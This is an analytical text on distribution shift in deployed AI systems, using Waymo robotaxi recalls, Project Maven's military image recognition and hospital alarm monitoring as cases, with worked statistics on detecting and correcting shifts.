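Waymo then stopped freeway service nationwide and filed the November recall for closed lanes. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026), Waymo attributes the problem to "unusual circumstances". The new incidents show that the June update did not work for every closure. Closures may vary more than the developers' examples did, which would be distribution shift, or the update may have failed on closures like those in the spring.

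### School buses

The school-bus recall has the best-documented cause, a change in Waymo's software rather than in the driving environment. Waymo's cars had long included features to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicts what other road users will do, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). After that, the software sometimes classified a Waymo car waiting behind or beside a stopped school bus as blocking it, and the car drove off while the bus's lights were still flashing.

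The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that in one case a student was still in the road. The fault caused no collisions, so it is easy to miss in crash data.

Rare conditions may still explain why tests did not catch the fault before the release. If new software is tested on the road during the summer holidays, the cars encounter few school buses, just as the summer records used to test a sepsis alarm contain few influenza cases. This is a guess, but a developer could easily check it.

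On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the fix had worked. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the reported incidents came after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said every car had the new software, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* (2026). This is strong evidence that the fix did not end the problem, but weaker evidence that it had no effect, because the period after the fix was much longer. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the fix was complete, and the query opened almost a year after that. If the monthly rate of incidents had stayed constant, about 85% of them would fall in the later period. If only half did, the rate would have dropped by about 80%.

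Fleet growth and school holidays complicate this comparison. Waymo says it has received no citations over school buses since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). That is encouraging, though police do not see every violation.

### Hand signals and a power cut

The second November recall followed a crash on 8 May 2026 at a junction where police were directing traffic. *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (AutoSpies, 2026) reports that the car stopped at an officer's signal, but crossing traffic then blocked its view of the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. Since the car had recognised the signal, the likelier fault is that the software did not retain the instruction once the officer was out of sight. More test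 encounters with officers might have exposed this fault, but distribution shift did not cause it.

IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026) reports that a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 left Waymo's cars standing in traffic and caused gridlock. A broken traffic light is normally a rare, isolated event, but a power cut disables many lights at once, so the cars' difficulties are no longer independent. The halt alone does not show whether the cars misread the dark lights or were waiting for help.

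Remote staff can assist Waymo's cars, but too many simultaneous requests would exceed their capacity. If each of 1,000 cars needs two minutes of help every ten hours, three or four people can handle the work, but if each needs it every ten minutes, the company needs 200 people. Tests with one dark traffic light at a time would never reveal this limit. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) reports that at least a hundred robotaxis of the technology company Baidu stopped in traffic in China in April 2026. These stops may also have had a common cause.

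### The fleet's crash record

Despite these failures, Waymo's overall crash record is very good. Waymo reports that, through June 2026, its cars had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed. These figures include crashes regardless of fault.

The 95% reduction means 55 fewer crashes, which implies about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. A count of 3 is small, but the gap is too wide for chance to explain. If the crashes are independent and the human figure is exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 85% to 99%.

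The figure for human drivers is the harder part of the comparison because it has to be estimated. Lin and colleagues note that federal crash reports do not include the mileage needed to calculate a rate. Waymo has the mileage, so its studies can make comparisons that the public data do not allow, but the company has an interest in the result. Lin and colleagues consider such studies stronger evidence than raw crash counts and recommend independent replication where possible.

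Outsiders have partly checked the safety record. Quartz (2026) reports that the research includes work with the reinsurer Swiss Re and has passed peer review, and NPR reports that analyses by the news site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that the cars are safer than human drivers. An analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that the crash rate per million miles was falling. Crashes in Los Angeles had tripled in a year, but the company had also put more cars on the road. These checks make it likely that the overall safety advantage is real, though much of their mileage data comes from Waymo.

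The crash record and the recalls are compatible because most of the events behind the recalls involved no collision, so they could not affect the crash rate. Even if they had involved collisions, the rate would have changed little. Between the end of March and the end of June 2026, the fleet drove about 50 million miles and had the 13 construction-zone events listed in the June recall. If one in ten of those events had caused a serious injury, Waymo's total would have risen from about 3 crashes to about 4, and its advantage over human drivers would have fallen from 95% to about 93%.

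In a March 2026 version of its safety page, Waymo compared its cars with human drivers on surface streets, not freeways, so freeway crashes might not have counted. A regulator deciding whether to allow freeway driving would learn more from how many construction zones the cars had encountered and what share they had handled correctly than from this comparison.

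## Military systems: scarce data, new theatres and an opponent

An army often has to fight in a place and season it did not choose, whereas a robotaxi company can suspend its service when a storm approaches. Military image-recognition systems also have few pictures of the most important enemy equipment to learn from, because the enemy hides it. Once such a system starts finding targets, the enemy has a reason to change how those targets look.

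### Few images of the right objects

Pictures of pedestrians and streetlights are much easier to get than pictures of Chinese or Russian surface-to-air missiles, as *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* points out. Armed forces may have plenty of satellite or drone images from above but very few from any other angle.

This scarcity weakens testing as well as training. Suppose an army has 200 independent images of a new missile launcher and keeps 100 for testing. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 13.6 points at 95% confidence, so a measured detection rate of 80% is compatible with a true rate from 66% to 94%. If the images show only a few launchers filmed on a few days, the effective sample size is smaller than 100 and the uncertainty is greater.

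A military can have years of footage but little usable training data. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter and author of a 2026 book about the project, told The Wire China that the team had access to several years of old recordings but could not integrate them with current systems. Volunteers from the armed services labelled images inconsistently, and some wrote expletives on them. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which oversees part of Maven, now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone.

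Open research on military targets relies heavily on MSTAR, a collection of radar images of vehicles from the 1990s. Researchers usually train a model on images taken at a depression angle of 17 degrees (the radar's angle below horizontal) and test it on the same types of vehicle at 15 degrees. Neural networks classify about 99% of these test images correctly. But the two angles are almost the same, and images of one type of vehicle were often taken on the same patch of ground, so a network can use the background to identify the type. Researchers therefore also test models under "extended operating conditions", such as a steeper angle or a different version of the same tank. Those results are a better guide to performance in war than the standard score.

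Simulated images can supply the missing angles. In importance-weighting terms, they make p_train(x) greater than zero for views that no real photograph covers. They also introduce another distribution shift, because simulated metal, soil and sensor noise differ from their real counterparts. If a developer simulates the enemy's vehicles but photographs friendly ones, the model can use traces of the simulator as a shortcut for identifying enemy vehicles. Testing on more simulated images would not reveal this shortcut, so the few real images may be more useful for testing than for training.

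### A missile seen from above

In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior intelligence officer in the US Air Force, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. The program first received data from a sensor viewing a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from another viewing several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said that the program was right "maybe about 25 percent" of the time but gave its answers 90% confidence, and he blamed the training data.

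A confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1 of being right, but the true odds were 1 to 3, so the program's odds were 27 times too high. Acting only on confident detections would have given an operator little protection, since most of the wrong ones presumably had high confidence scores too.

High confidence on unfamiliar inputs is a normal result of how classifiers work. Suppose a logistic regression separates missiles from trucks by length alone, and its log-odds for "missile" are the length in metres minus 8. An 11-metre object gets log-odds of 3, or a probability of 95%. A 30-metre barn gets log-odds of 22, or a probability of almost 100%, although the training data contained nothing of that length, because the model's confidence grows with distance from the boundary between the classes.

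Simpson's account is an official's remark, not a published study, and he did not give the number of images or possible answers. With four equally likely answers, 25% accuracy would be no better than guessing, and with two it would be worse. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the test can't show which of them lowered the accuracy. His admission is still useful because the Air Force had no obvious interest in making its own program look worse than it was.

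### The tanks and the weather

A more famous story about military image recognition is probably a legend. In the usual version, the US Army trains a neural network to find tanks hidden among trees. The network classifies every held-out photograph correctly but does no better than chance on a new set. The researchers discover that the original tank photographs were all taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

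*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions of the story going back to 1992 and finds no primary source for any of them. The versions contradict one another: some put the tanks in sunshine and others under cloud. In one, the photographer photographed the tanks in the morning and the empty range after lunch, and in another, two rolls of film were developed to different brightness. In others, the network has to tell American tanks from Soviet ones, or real tanks from plywood ones.

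The closest real project is a study of tank recognition in aerial photographs that Laveen Kanal and Neal Randall published in 1964. Their paper does not mention such a failure, and Kanal later recalled that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. A preliminary study from 1962 also describes a processing step that would have made the mistake less likely. The step, a Laplacian, compares each point of an image with its neighbours:

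(sum of the four neighbours' brightness) − 4 × (brightness of the point)

Adding the same amount of light everywhere adds four units to the first part and subtracts four from the second, so the result does not change. The story may have started when the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s whether something like this could have happened.

The mistake in the story is possible, and a held-out test would miss it for the reason given there. But the pneumonia and COVID-19 networks are better examples, because researchers published what those networks had learned and how they found out.

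### Maven outside the desert

Maven's first algorithms went to Somalia in 2017. They judged each video frame separately, so their markings flickered on and off, and analysts soon stopped using them, as Manson recounts in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026). Analysts later tried again with help from a Maven contractor, and during a live raid an algorithm found a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen. But more than half of Maven's detections at this stage were wrong, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book.

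The algorithms eventually became good enough in desert conditions, but they failed when the military used them elsewhere. In the Philippines, the objects were different and the background was mostly green. In Ukraine, the algorithms could not recognise objects in snow. They also could not tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, so they were no use for assessing damage.

The best-known figures on Project Maven's accuracy come from Bloomberg. *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields* (York, 2024) repeats them, reporting that soldiers correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, while Maven does so about 60% of the time, and about 30% in snow. Air Force Times attributes the figures to Pentagon data but describes them as accuracy on objects in general, with Maven's falling below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility.

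| Setting | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Somalia, early use | More than half of detections wrong |
| Philippines | Accuracy of 30% or lower |
| Ukraine, before retraining | Detection scores of 10% to 30% |
| Tanks in several types of imagery, published in 2024 | About 60%, against 84% for soldiers |
| The same in snow | About 30% |

These figures can't be compared closely. The Somali figure is based on the share of detections that were wrong, so it concerns positive predictive value (PPV), while the tank figures seem to give the share of tanks that Maven recognised. The 60% may also depend on how much snow was in the test, as the pedestrian detector's results did. All the figures come from Manson's reporting or from her employer, so they do not independently confirm one another. The pattern is harder to dismiss than any single figure, because accuracy fell with each move and rose again after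 retraining on local images.

The soldiers' 84% and the system's 60% don't settle which is better. Manson says the Maven team lacked a human baseline for a long time, and argued that the comparison was unfair anyway because an algorithm can search areas that no human could. Suppose 1,000 tanks are spread evenly over a region, and analysts have time to examine a tenth of it. At 84%, they find 84 tanks. A system that searches the whole region finds 600 at 60%, and 300 even in snow. But if more than half of its detections are wrong, it also produces over 600 false alarms along with the 600 tanks, and somebody has to check every detection.

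Since 2024, officials have said much more about Maven's speed and reach than about its accuracy. According to Breaking Defense (2025), the NGA's director said in May 2025 that one targeting cell had cut its time from hours to minutes in an exercise. In an interview with The Cipher Brief, the agency measured a good year by how quickly the models process images, and said the delay had fallen by 80%. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* page claims "high accuracy".

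The Maven Smart System, software that displays these detections alongside other intelligence, has spread to more than 100,000 users, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October 2026. Many of these people may never use the image recognition, so the growth is weak evidence that the image recognition works.

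Outsiders can't easily fill the gap. Kraus notes that the project has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study of how the military developed the Maven Smart System, calls details of the system inappropriate to publish. There is a good reason for this secrecy, since an enemy who knew the conditions in which Maven fails could imitate them. But the secrecy also prevents the public, and perhaps many of the 100,000 users, from knowing whether the 30% figure for snow has improved.

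### An opponent who reacts

An opponent can produce every form of distribution shift. Covering tanks with nets causes a covariate shift if an image of a netted tank still means a tank, and moving tanks from one sector to another causes a label shift. Decoys cause a concept shift. Suppose a detector reports 90% of tanks and 90% of decoys that look just like them. With 100 tanks and no decoys, it reports 90 targets, all real. After the enemy adds 300 decoys, it reports 360 targets, of which 90 are real, so its positive predictive value (PPV) is 25%. Retraining on the same kind of image cannot help, because such an image now has a 25% chance of showing a real tank. Separating tanks from decoys requires different information, such as a heat reading or a later image that shows whether the object has moved.

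Weather also changes the mix of inputs, but not in response to the detector's weaknesses. An opponent who knows those weaknesses will shift weight to the inputs with the highest loss, making the covariance of weights and loss as large as he can.

This defeats methods that first estimate the distribution in use and then fit a model to it. Suppose an army can run only one of two models at a time, and the enemy can hide vehicles under nets or among trees. The models find the following shares of vehicles:

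| | Under nets | Among trees |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 30% |
| Model B | 40% | 70% |
| Random choice: A on 3 flights in 8, B on 5 in 8 | 55% | 55% |

Suppose the enemy hid its vehicles under nets last month, so the developer chooses Model A, expecting it to find 80% of them. The enemy notices its losses and moves into the trees, where Model A finds 30%. The developer gathers images from the trees and switches to Model B, expecting it to find 70%. The enemy goes back to nets, and Model B finds 40%. The army finds only 30% to 40% of vehicles month after month, even though each model was the best choice for the latest data and each held-out test was accurate for the vehicles it covered.

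Importance weights would not help, because weights that were correct for last month become wrong as soon as the enemy moves. Retraining repeats in a cycle, as it did for the hospital alarm with a fixed threshold, because each switch to a new model makes the whole enemy force change its behaviour too.

The army can do better by choosing the model for each flight at random instead of trying to predict the enemy's choice. If it uses Model A on a share p of flights, it finds 40 + 40p percent of vehicles under nets and 70 − 40p percent of those among trees. Both rates are 55% at p = 3/8, so the enemy gains nothing by moving. On last month's images, however, this policy would score 55%, while Model A scored 80%. A team judged only by held-out accuracy would therefore use Model A alone, which does worse once the enemy moves to the trees.

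The example assumes that hiding has no drawbacks, but a tank that stays under trees cannot join an attack. A detector can therefore be useful even when it finds nothing, if it keeps tanks hidden. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs a Ukrainian drone company, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because they are camouflaged. But he considers it effective in "massive offensive operations", where the attacker cannot camouflage everything. His figure is an estimate, not the result of a controlled test, though a manufacturer would be more likely to overstate it than understate it.

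Combining different kinds of sensor also makes a single disguise less effective, and keeping test results and model details secret makes weaknesses harder to find. Before deployment, a separate team can play the opponent and look for inputs that make the model fail, which comes closer to measuring the worst case than any random sample does. None of these defences guarantees protection against a disguise that nobody on the team thought of.

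### How fast models go out of date in Ukraine

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, American soldiers from the 18th Airborne Corps set up a targeting cell in Europe. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that Maven's algorithms had not been adapted to Ukraine, to snow or to tanks. The military gathered more satellite images, including some of the long column of tanks on the road to Kyiv, and had technology companies retrain the algorithms overnight. Detection scores began to recover, though it took time. By May, the corps was frequently passing possible targets to Ukraine, with 267 on its busiest day, according to Kraus.

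So a model could be almost useless on the first day of a war and useful a few months later. Even with overnight retraining, accuracy in snow was still half the usual level in figures Bloomberg published two years after the invasion. The column near Kyiv was also a selected sample. Its tanks were on a road in the open, so a model trained on them would have learned little about tanks in hiding.

New battlefield data can be biased in the same way as data from the car that saved a clip only if its detector had worked. Suppose an army faces 600 vehicles in the open and 400 hidden ones, and finds 90% of the first group but 20% of the second. It will have images of 540 exposed vehicles and 80 hidden ones. Hidden vehicles are 40% of the enemy's force but only 13% of the new training images. The army is therefore missing many of the examples it most needs, and retraining mostly improves the model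 on targets it already finds.

How much retraining helps depends on how long it takes and how often the enemy changes methods. Suppose an up-to-date model finds 80% of vehicles, an outdated one finds 30%, and the enemy changes methods every 60 days. If gathering images, labelling them and retraining takes 10 days, the army has an up-to-date model for 50 days out of 60 and finds 72% of vehicles on average. If it takes 40 days, the average is 47%. If it takes 60 days or more, the model is always out of date and the average is 30%.

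Militaries therefore now collect data in advance and argue over it. Manson expects Ukraine and Russia to produce about four million drones each in 2026, and every drone with a camera could supply images. York, citing the *New York Times*, reports that Ukraine uses a version of Maven without the most sensitive American intelligence, so allies do not all work from the same inputs. NATO acquired its own version of Maven in spring 2025.

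The United States began a large effort in 2023 to photograph Chinese vessels, so that it would not enter a war in the Pacific with algorithms as unprepared as they were in Ukraine. In a demonstration for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, an algorithm recognised a Chinese destroyer. Yet Manson reports that accuracy at sea is still lower than anyone would like. On a small boat with one camera, spray on the lens can interrupt tracking. Some drone makers preferred their own algorithms to Maven's, although Manson understands that theirs were trained on much less data.

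Some officials accept a higher error rate at sea because a missed shot there usually hits water, whereas in a city it may hit civilians. The loss from a false alarm is smaller at sea, so the same detector can be acceptable there but not in a city. This reasoning assumes that civilian ships have left the area and that the algorithm does not mistake friendly vessels for enemy ones. The enemy may also jam the radio link, which is a main reason for wanting drones that choose targets on their own. With the link jammed, nobody could correct the detector when conditions change.

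A target list can go out of date even if no model does. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, a Tomahawk missile struck an elementary school in Minab. UN and Iranian officials said at least 168 people died. Satellite images show that the building was inside a Revolutionary Guard naval compound until a wall separated them sometime between 2013 and 2016. According to Air Force Times, people briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that the military had based the coordinates on old intelligence that did not show the school.

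The correct label for the same coordinates had changed, as happens in concept shift. Members of Congress asked whether Maven had identified the school as a target, but had received no official explanation when Air Force Times published its report. Former officials put the blame on people who had supplied outdated data, not on AI. If they are right, better image recognition in the missile or the software would not have corrected the target list, but a routine check of old entries against new images might have.

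### Testing for war

The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) examined how the US Air Force should test AI-enabled systems. The committee found that methods from 70 years of flight testing do not carry over directly, and it called for AI-specific procedures as soon as possible. It treats testing as continuing throughout a system's life. An aircraft is largely the same a year after passing its tests, but retraining a model produces a new decision rule, and even an unchanged model may face a different enemy.

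According to the committee, the right amount of testing for a system depends on urgency, risk and how predictable the system has to be. Users will compare the system with what they had before. That comparison needs a baseline, which Maven's team lacked at first.

The committee also distinguishes an independent system, which people operate through an interface, from a joint cognitive system, in which people and software solve a problem together. It lists Project Maven as an independent system. That classification seems too narrow for targeting, because whether a false detection leads to a strike depends on the person who reviews it. According to Kraus, one officer described approving the algorithm's conclusions with a rapid "Accept. Accept. Accept." Testing the algorithm alone, or with officers who had unlimited time, would not reveal such hasty approval.

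American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not always require a person to approve each strike. Manson told Hendrix that the phrase implies something closer to supervision. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapon systems, Directive 3000.09, also requires realistic testing against adversaries who adapt, and new tests after machine learning changes how a system operates. These requirements address the right problem, but testers still have to imagine what a real enemy would do.

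The NGA began a pilot scheme in August 2024 to accredit image-recognition models for robustness and reliability, as DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* (2024) reports. The scheme includes a standard model card, which describes a model and its test results. MeriTalk reports that the agency later accredited its first two models, one of them from Maven. By May 2026 it was inviting companies to a 90-day accreditation process, according to ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (2026).

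Although 90 days is short for a government procedure, companies in the war retrain models overnight. In the example of an enemy who changes methods every 60 days, a model that had to wait 90 days for approval would always be out of date. Skipping the test would also be dangerous, because retraining on a few hundred new images can worsen performance on older targets. One option is to accredit the procedure for collecting images, retraining and checking the result, and then run a short test on each new version. With 100 fresh images, that test would have a margin of 13.6 points, so it could detect a collapse like the one in the Philippines but not a modest decline.

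The remaining source of evidence is errors in the field, and the military learns from them only if somebody investigates. Air Force Times, citing *Politico*, reports that in early 2026 the Pentagon cut the staff of its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence by about 90% and reduced Central Command's team for assessing civilian casualties from ten people to one. With fewer investigators, more wrong strikes will stay recorded as correct, and any accuracy figure calculated from those records will be too high.

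## Detecting a shift and correcting for it

Investigations of errors come late in hospitals, on roads and in war, so developers also look for earlier warning signs. They can monitor a system's inputs, its outputs, or its performance once outcomes are known. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, a review by Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), describes much the same method for all three: compare a measure on recent cases with its value on a reference set, and raise an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold. Inputs are available immediately and outcomes arrive last, but only outcomes show whether the predictions were right.

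### Monitoring the inputs

The simplest input monitor counts missing values, which rose before or alongside the loss of calibration in Kopanitsa's hospital systems. A two-sample test is more general. It checks whether two sets of cases could plausibly have come from the same distribution. One version uses the kind of classifier that estimates the divergence in the bound by Ben-David and colleagues, and measures how accurately it tells old cases from new ones in a held-out set with equal numbers of each. If the classifier calls every input in a region A "old" and all others "new", its accuracy is

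½ [1 + P_old(A) − P_new(A)]

The best possible classifier uses the region whose probability differs most between the two distributions, and this difference is the total variation distance. Subtracting 50% from that classifier's accuracy and doubling the result gives the distance. The same calculation for any other classifier gives a lower limit on it.

*Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (Lu, Wang et al., 2026) applied this test to road tests of a single version of a driving system. The classifier distinguished two weeks in the same region with 53.3% accuracy, and two regions in the same week with 66.5%. The distances are therefore at least 0.07 and 0.33, so by this measure changing the region mattered about five times as much as changing the week.

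Statistical significance is a poor guide to the size of a shift. With 20,000 test cases, Hoeffding's margin is about one point, so an accuracy of 51.5% would be significant. In two artificial comparisons by Lu and colleagues, the classifier reached 53.1% when the datasets differed in one small region and 64.9% when they differed broadly. The p-value was 0.012 both times, the smallest their test could produce.

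Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026) offer *dashi*, a free software library that uses the Jensen-Shannon distance to compare hospital records from different months or hospitals. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If the share of patients without a lactate value rises from 20% to 40%, the distance for that input is 0.19. The library also trains a model on each batch of data and tests it on the others, because the distance alone does not show whether a shift affects predictions.

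These tests compare whole batches of cases, but a car must detect an unfamiliar image as soon as it arrives. Out-of-distribution detection scores how unfamiliar each input is. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) explains why restricting a car to its operational design domain (ODD) is not enough. The ODD of a car built for Europe excludes Chinese traffic signs but includes rare European ones, which the model may never have learned because they appear in only a few training images.

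A common score is Hotelling's T². If the features are uncorrelated, it is the sum of each feature's squared distance from its training average, measured in standard deviations. The model that separated missiles from trucks by length was almost 100% sure that a 30-metre barn was a missile. If the training objects had an average length of 8 metres and a standard deviation of 2 metres, the barn is 11 standard deviations from the average, and its T² of 121 shows that it is unlike the training data despite the model's confidence.

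Detectors that flag unfamiliar images are hard to use when such images are rare. Suppose one image in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector flags 90% of unfamiliar images and 5% of familiar ones. It then produces about 55 false alarms for every correct one. Braking at each false alarm would itself make a car dangerous.

### Alarms without harm and harm without alarms

If a hospital changed the logo in the corner of its X-rays, a classifier could tell old images from new ones perfectly, and the total variation distance between the two distributions would be 1. A pneumonia model that ignores the corner would perform as well as before, because the covariance of the importance weights and the loss would be zero.

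A concept shift, by contrast, can change the correct labels without changing the inputs. The new sepsis definition left the charts unchanged, so no test on the inputs would detect it, however much data the hospital had.

Monitoring outputs avoids the false alarm about the logo, since a model that ignores the logo gives the same scores as before. But it would still miss the new definition. A fixed model computes its scores from the inputs alone, so the distribution of scores can't change unless the distribution of inputs does.

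Input shifts may still be useful warnings if they often accompany a loss of performance. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, using 239,246 admissions in MIMIC-IV, a public collection of records from a Boston hospital. They measured how much the data differed between years from 2008 to 2019. They then trained models on each year's data to predict death in hospital and tested them on every other year's.

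The years split into two groups by their data, 2008–2014 and 2015–2019, and by the sensitivity of a random forest model into 2008–2013 and 2014–2019. Both divisions fall close to the switch from ICD-9 to ICD-10 codes, and the anonymised dates can be off by a year. Models generally did best on data from the same side of the switch as their training data, even though the researchers had merged the codes into broad chapters to make the two versions comparable. The share of patients who died stayed stable, so label shift does not explain the result.

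The grouping of the data matched the grouping of performance significantly (P < 0.05) in 23 of 24 comparisons. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the test treats the 12 years as independent. Any two quantities with the same split years would give a P value of about 0.015, so an unrelated quantity that jumped in 2014 would also have matched significantly. The study makes a good case that the new codes harmed older models, but its comparison was retrospective and did not test whether an alarm would have come before the harm.

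### Monitoring the outputs in two hospital trusts

In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) report a feasibility study at two British hospital trusts. To simulate live use, they ran past chest X-rays through two commercial AI products and monitored the images, the outputs and readers' agreement with the AI. Each hospital kept its own images and shared only summary results. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the platform.

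The system gave each of 898 images at one trust a T² score based on 27 features and flagged 78. The paper reports that 90% of these had real quality problems, such as a badly positioned patient, though its counts suggest the figure is 85% (66 of 78). The number of flags is not evidence of a shift, because the researchers set the threshold slightly above the 90th percentile of the same images' scores. Just under a tenth of the images would exceed it regardless of their quality.

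For outputs, the system first estimated how often the AI should report each finding for patients of a given age and sex. It then kept a running total of the evidence that the odds had changed. To detect a doubling of the odds, it adds the following amount for a patient with an expected probability p:

ln(2/(1 + p)) if the AI reports the finding, and ln(1/(1 + p)) if it does not

With p = 0.10, each report adds 0.60 to the total and each patient without one subtracts 0.10. If nothing has changed, the total falls by about 0.03 per patient on average. If the odds have doubled, it rises by about 0.03 per patient on average and crosses the alarm limit after enough patients. This method, called a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, can detect a lasting change that is too small to see in any single week.

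The charts raised alarms for three findings with one product and for one finding with the other. Each chart had a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the researchers did not adjust for running many charts. A product with 20 findings, each checked for increases and decreases, would produce about two false alarms in a study of this kind. The study also contained no known shift, so it can't show how reliably the system would catch one.

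Readers' agreement with the AI did not increase over ten sessions at one trust, but at the other it rose, from about 70% to 83% in the fitted model. Luis and colleagues point out that without knowing the correct diagnoses, nobody can tell whether readers at the second trust had learned to trust the AI appropriately or had stopped checking it.

### What it costs to be sure

Only labelled results can settle such questions, and they require a lot of patients. Suppose an alarm had a sensitivity of p₀ at validation and has now fallen to p₁. For a test with 5% significance and an 80% chance of noticing the fall, the required number of positive cases is

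n = [ (1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁) ]²

Detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 85% requires about 316 patients with the disease ([(0.588 + 0.300)/0.05]²). If 2% of patients have the disease, a hospital needs nearly 16,000 patients to find that many.

| Fall in sensitivity | Positive cases | Patients at 2% prevalence | Patients at 10% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 80% | 86 | 4,300 | 860 |
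| 90% to 85% | 316 | 15,800 | 3,160 |
| 90% to 88% | 1,856 | 92,800 | 18,600 |

A hospital with 100 patients a day would need more than five months to notice the fall from 90% to 85%. In that time the alarm would miss about 47 sick patients, 16 more than it would have missed at 90%. The formula also treats the original 90% as exact. If that figure came from a sample of the same size, each sample would need 686 positive cases.

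Checking more often also raises the chance of a false alarm. A hospital that tests every month at 5% significance has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, if the months are independent. CUSUM charts handle repeated checks better because their designers set the alarm limit for the whole monitoring period.

Positive predictive value (PPV) is easier to monitor because reviewers only need to check patients for whom the alarm fired. Detecting a fall from 40% to 30% takes about 181 alarms. But monitoring PPV would miss a problem that stops the alarm from firing for sick patients, and PPV may fall only because the disease has become rarer.

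### Choosing a correction

Once a hospital or company has found a shift, the right correction depends on what changed and what data are available.

| Method | Data needed from the place of use | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Inputs | P(Y\|X) is unchanged and old data cover all new inputs |
| Label-shift correction | Inputs | P(X\|Y) is unchanged |
| Worst-case training | Some recent labelled cases | The future resembles a mix of past and present |
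| Domain generalisation | None | What holds at all training sites holds at the next |
| Retraining | Many labelled cases | The labels are right and future cases resemble them |

**Reweighting.** Importance weights are hard to calculate for road tests, because a scene with a dozen moving vehicles has no simple probability. Lu and colleagues therefore trained a network to summarise each scene in 64 numbers. A classifier then identifies groups of similar scenes that are more common in either the old week or the new one. Each old scene in such a group gets a weight equal to the group's new share divided by its old share, up to a cap. All other scenes keep a weight of 1.

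The method requires every kind of new scene to occur in the old data. It also requires scenes summarized by the same 64 numbers to have the same expected result in both periods, so the summary must not omit anything that affects the result. In a test with artificial data, the true value was 0.410, the uncorrected estimate 0.347 and the corrected one 0.392. On real drives, the corrected estimates for two later weeks were within 0.96% and 0.50% of the true values.

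The tests on real drives measured how often passengers would have felt uncomfortable, not how often cars crashed. Discomfort is much more common than crashes, so there were more events to weight. The method also fails when two datasets differ too broadly, and the main results on real drives correct only for changes between weeks. A company moving to a new city would have to correct for larger differences.

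Reweighting removes a bias but adds random error, so it helps only when there is enough data. For the pedestrian detector whose share of snowy images rises from 2% to 50%, Lu and colleagues' formula implies that reweighting starts to help at about 120 test images. Only two or three of those would show snow, so the estimate is rough, but a test set of 10,000 images is far larger.

**Label-shift correction.** Under label shift, a hospital can work out the new frequency of a disease from how often its alarm fires. If π is the unknown frequency, the share of patients with an alarm is

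a = sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)

Solving for π gives

π = (a − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the sepsis alarm, with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.90, fires for 11% of patients at a new hospital, π is 0.01/0.50, or 2%. The hospital can then adjust each patient's predicted odds to match π. With more than two outcomes, the same calculation uses the whole confusion matrix, which lists how often the model gives each answer for each true outcome. Lipton, Wang and Smola developed this version for arbitrary classifiers in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018).

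The estimate is unreliable when the disease is rare. If the specificity at the new hospital is really 0.89, the alarm fires for 12% of patients and the formula gives a frequency of 4%, twice the true value. Even with the right specificity, a sample of 10,000 patients gives a 95% interval from about 0.8% to 3.2%. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2020) found that another method works better on several image datasets, including photographs of diabetic eye disease. It first recalibrates the model and then finds the outcome frequencies that make the new inputs most likely. This method also works only if P(X|Y) stays the same.

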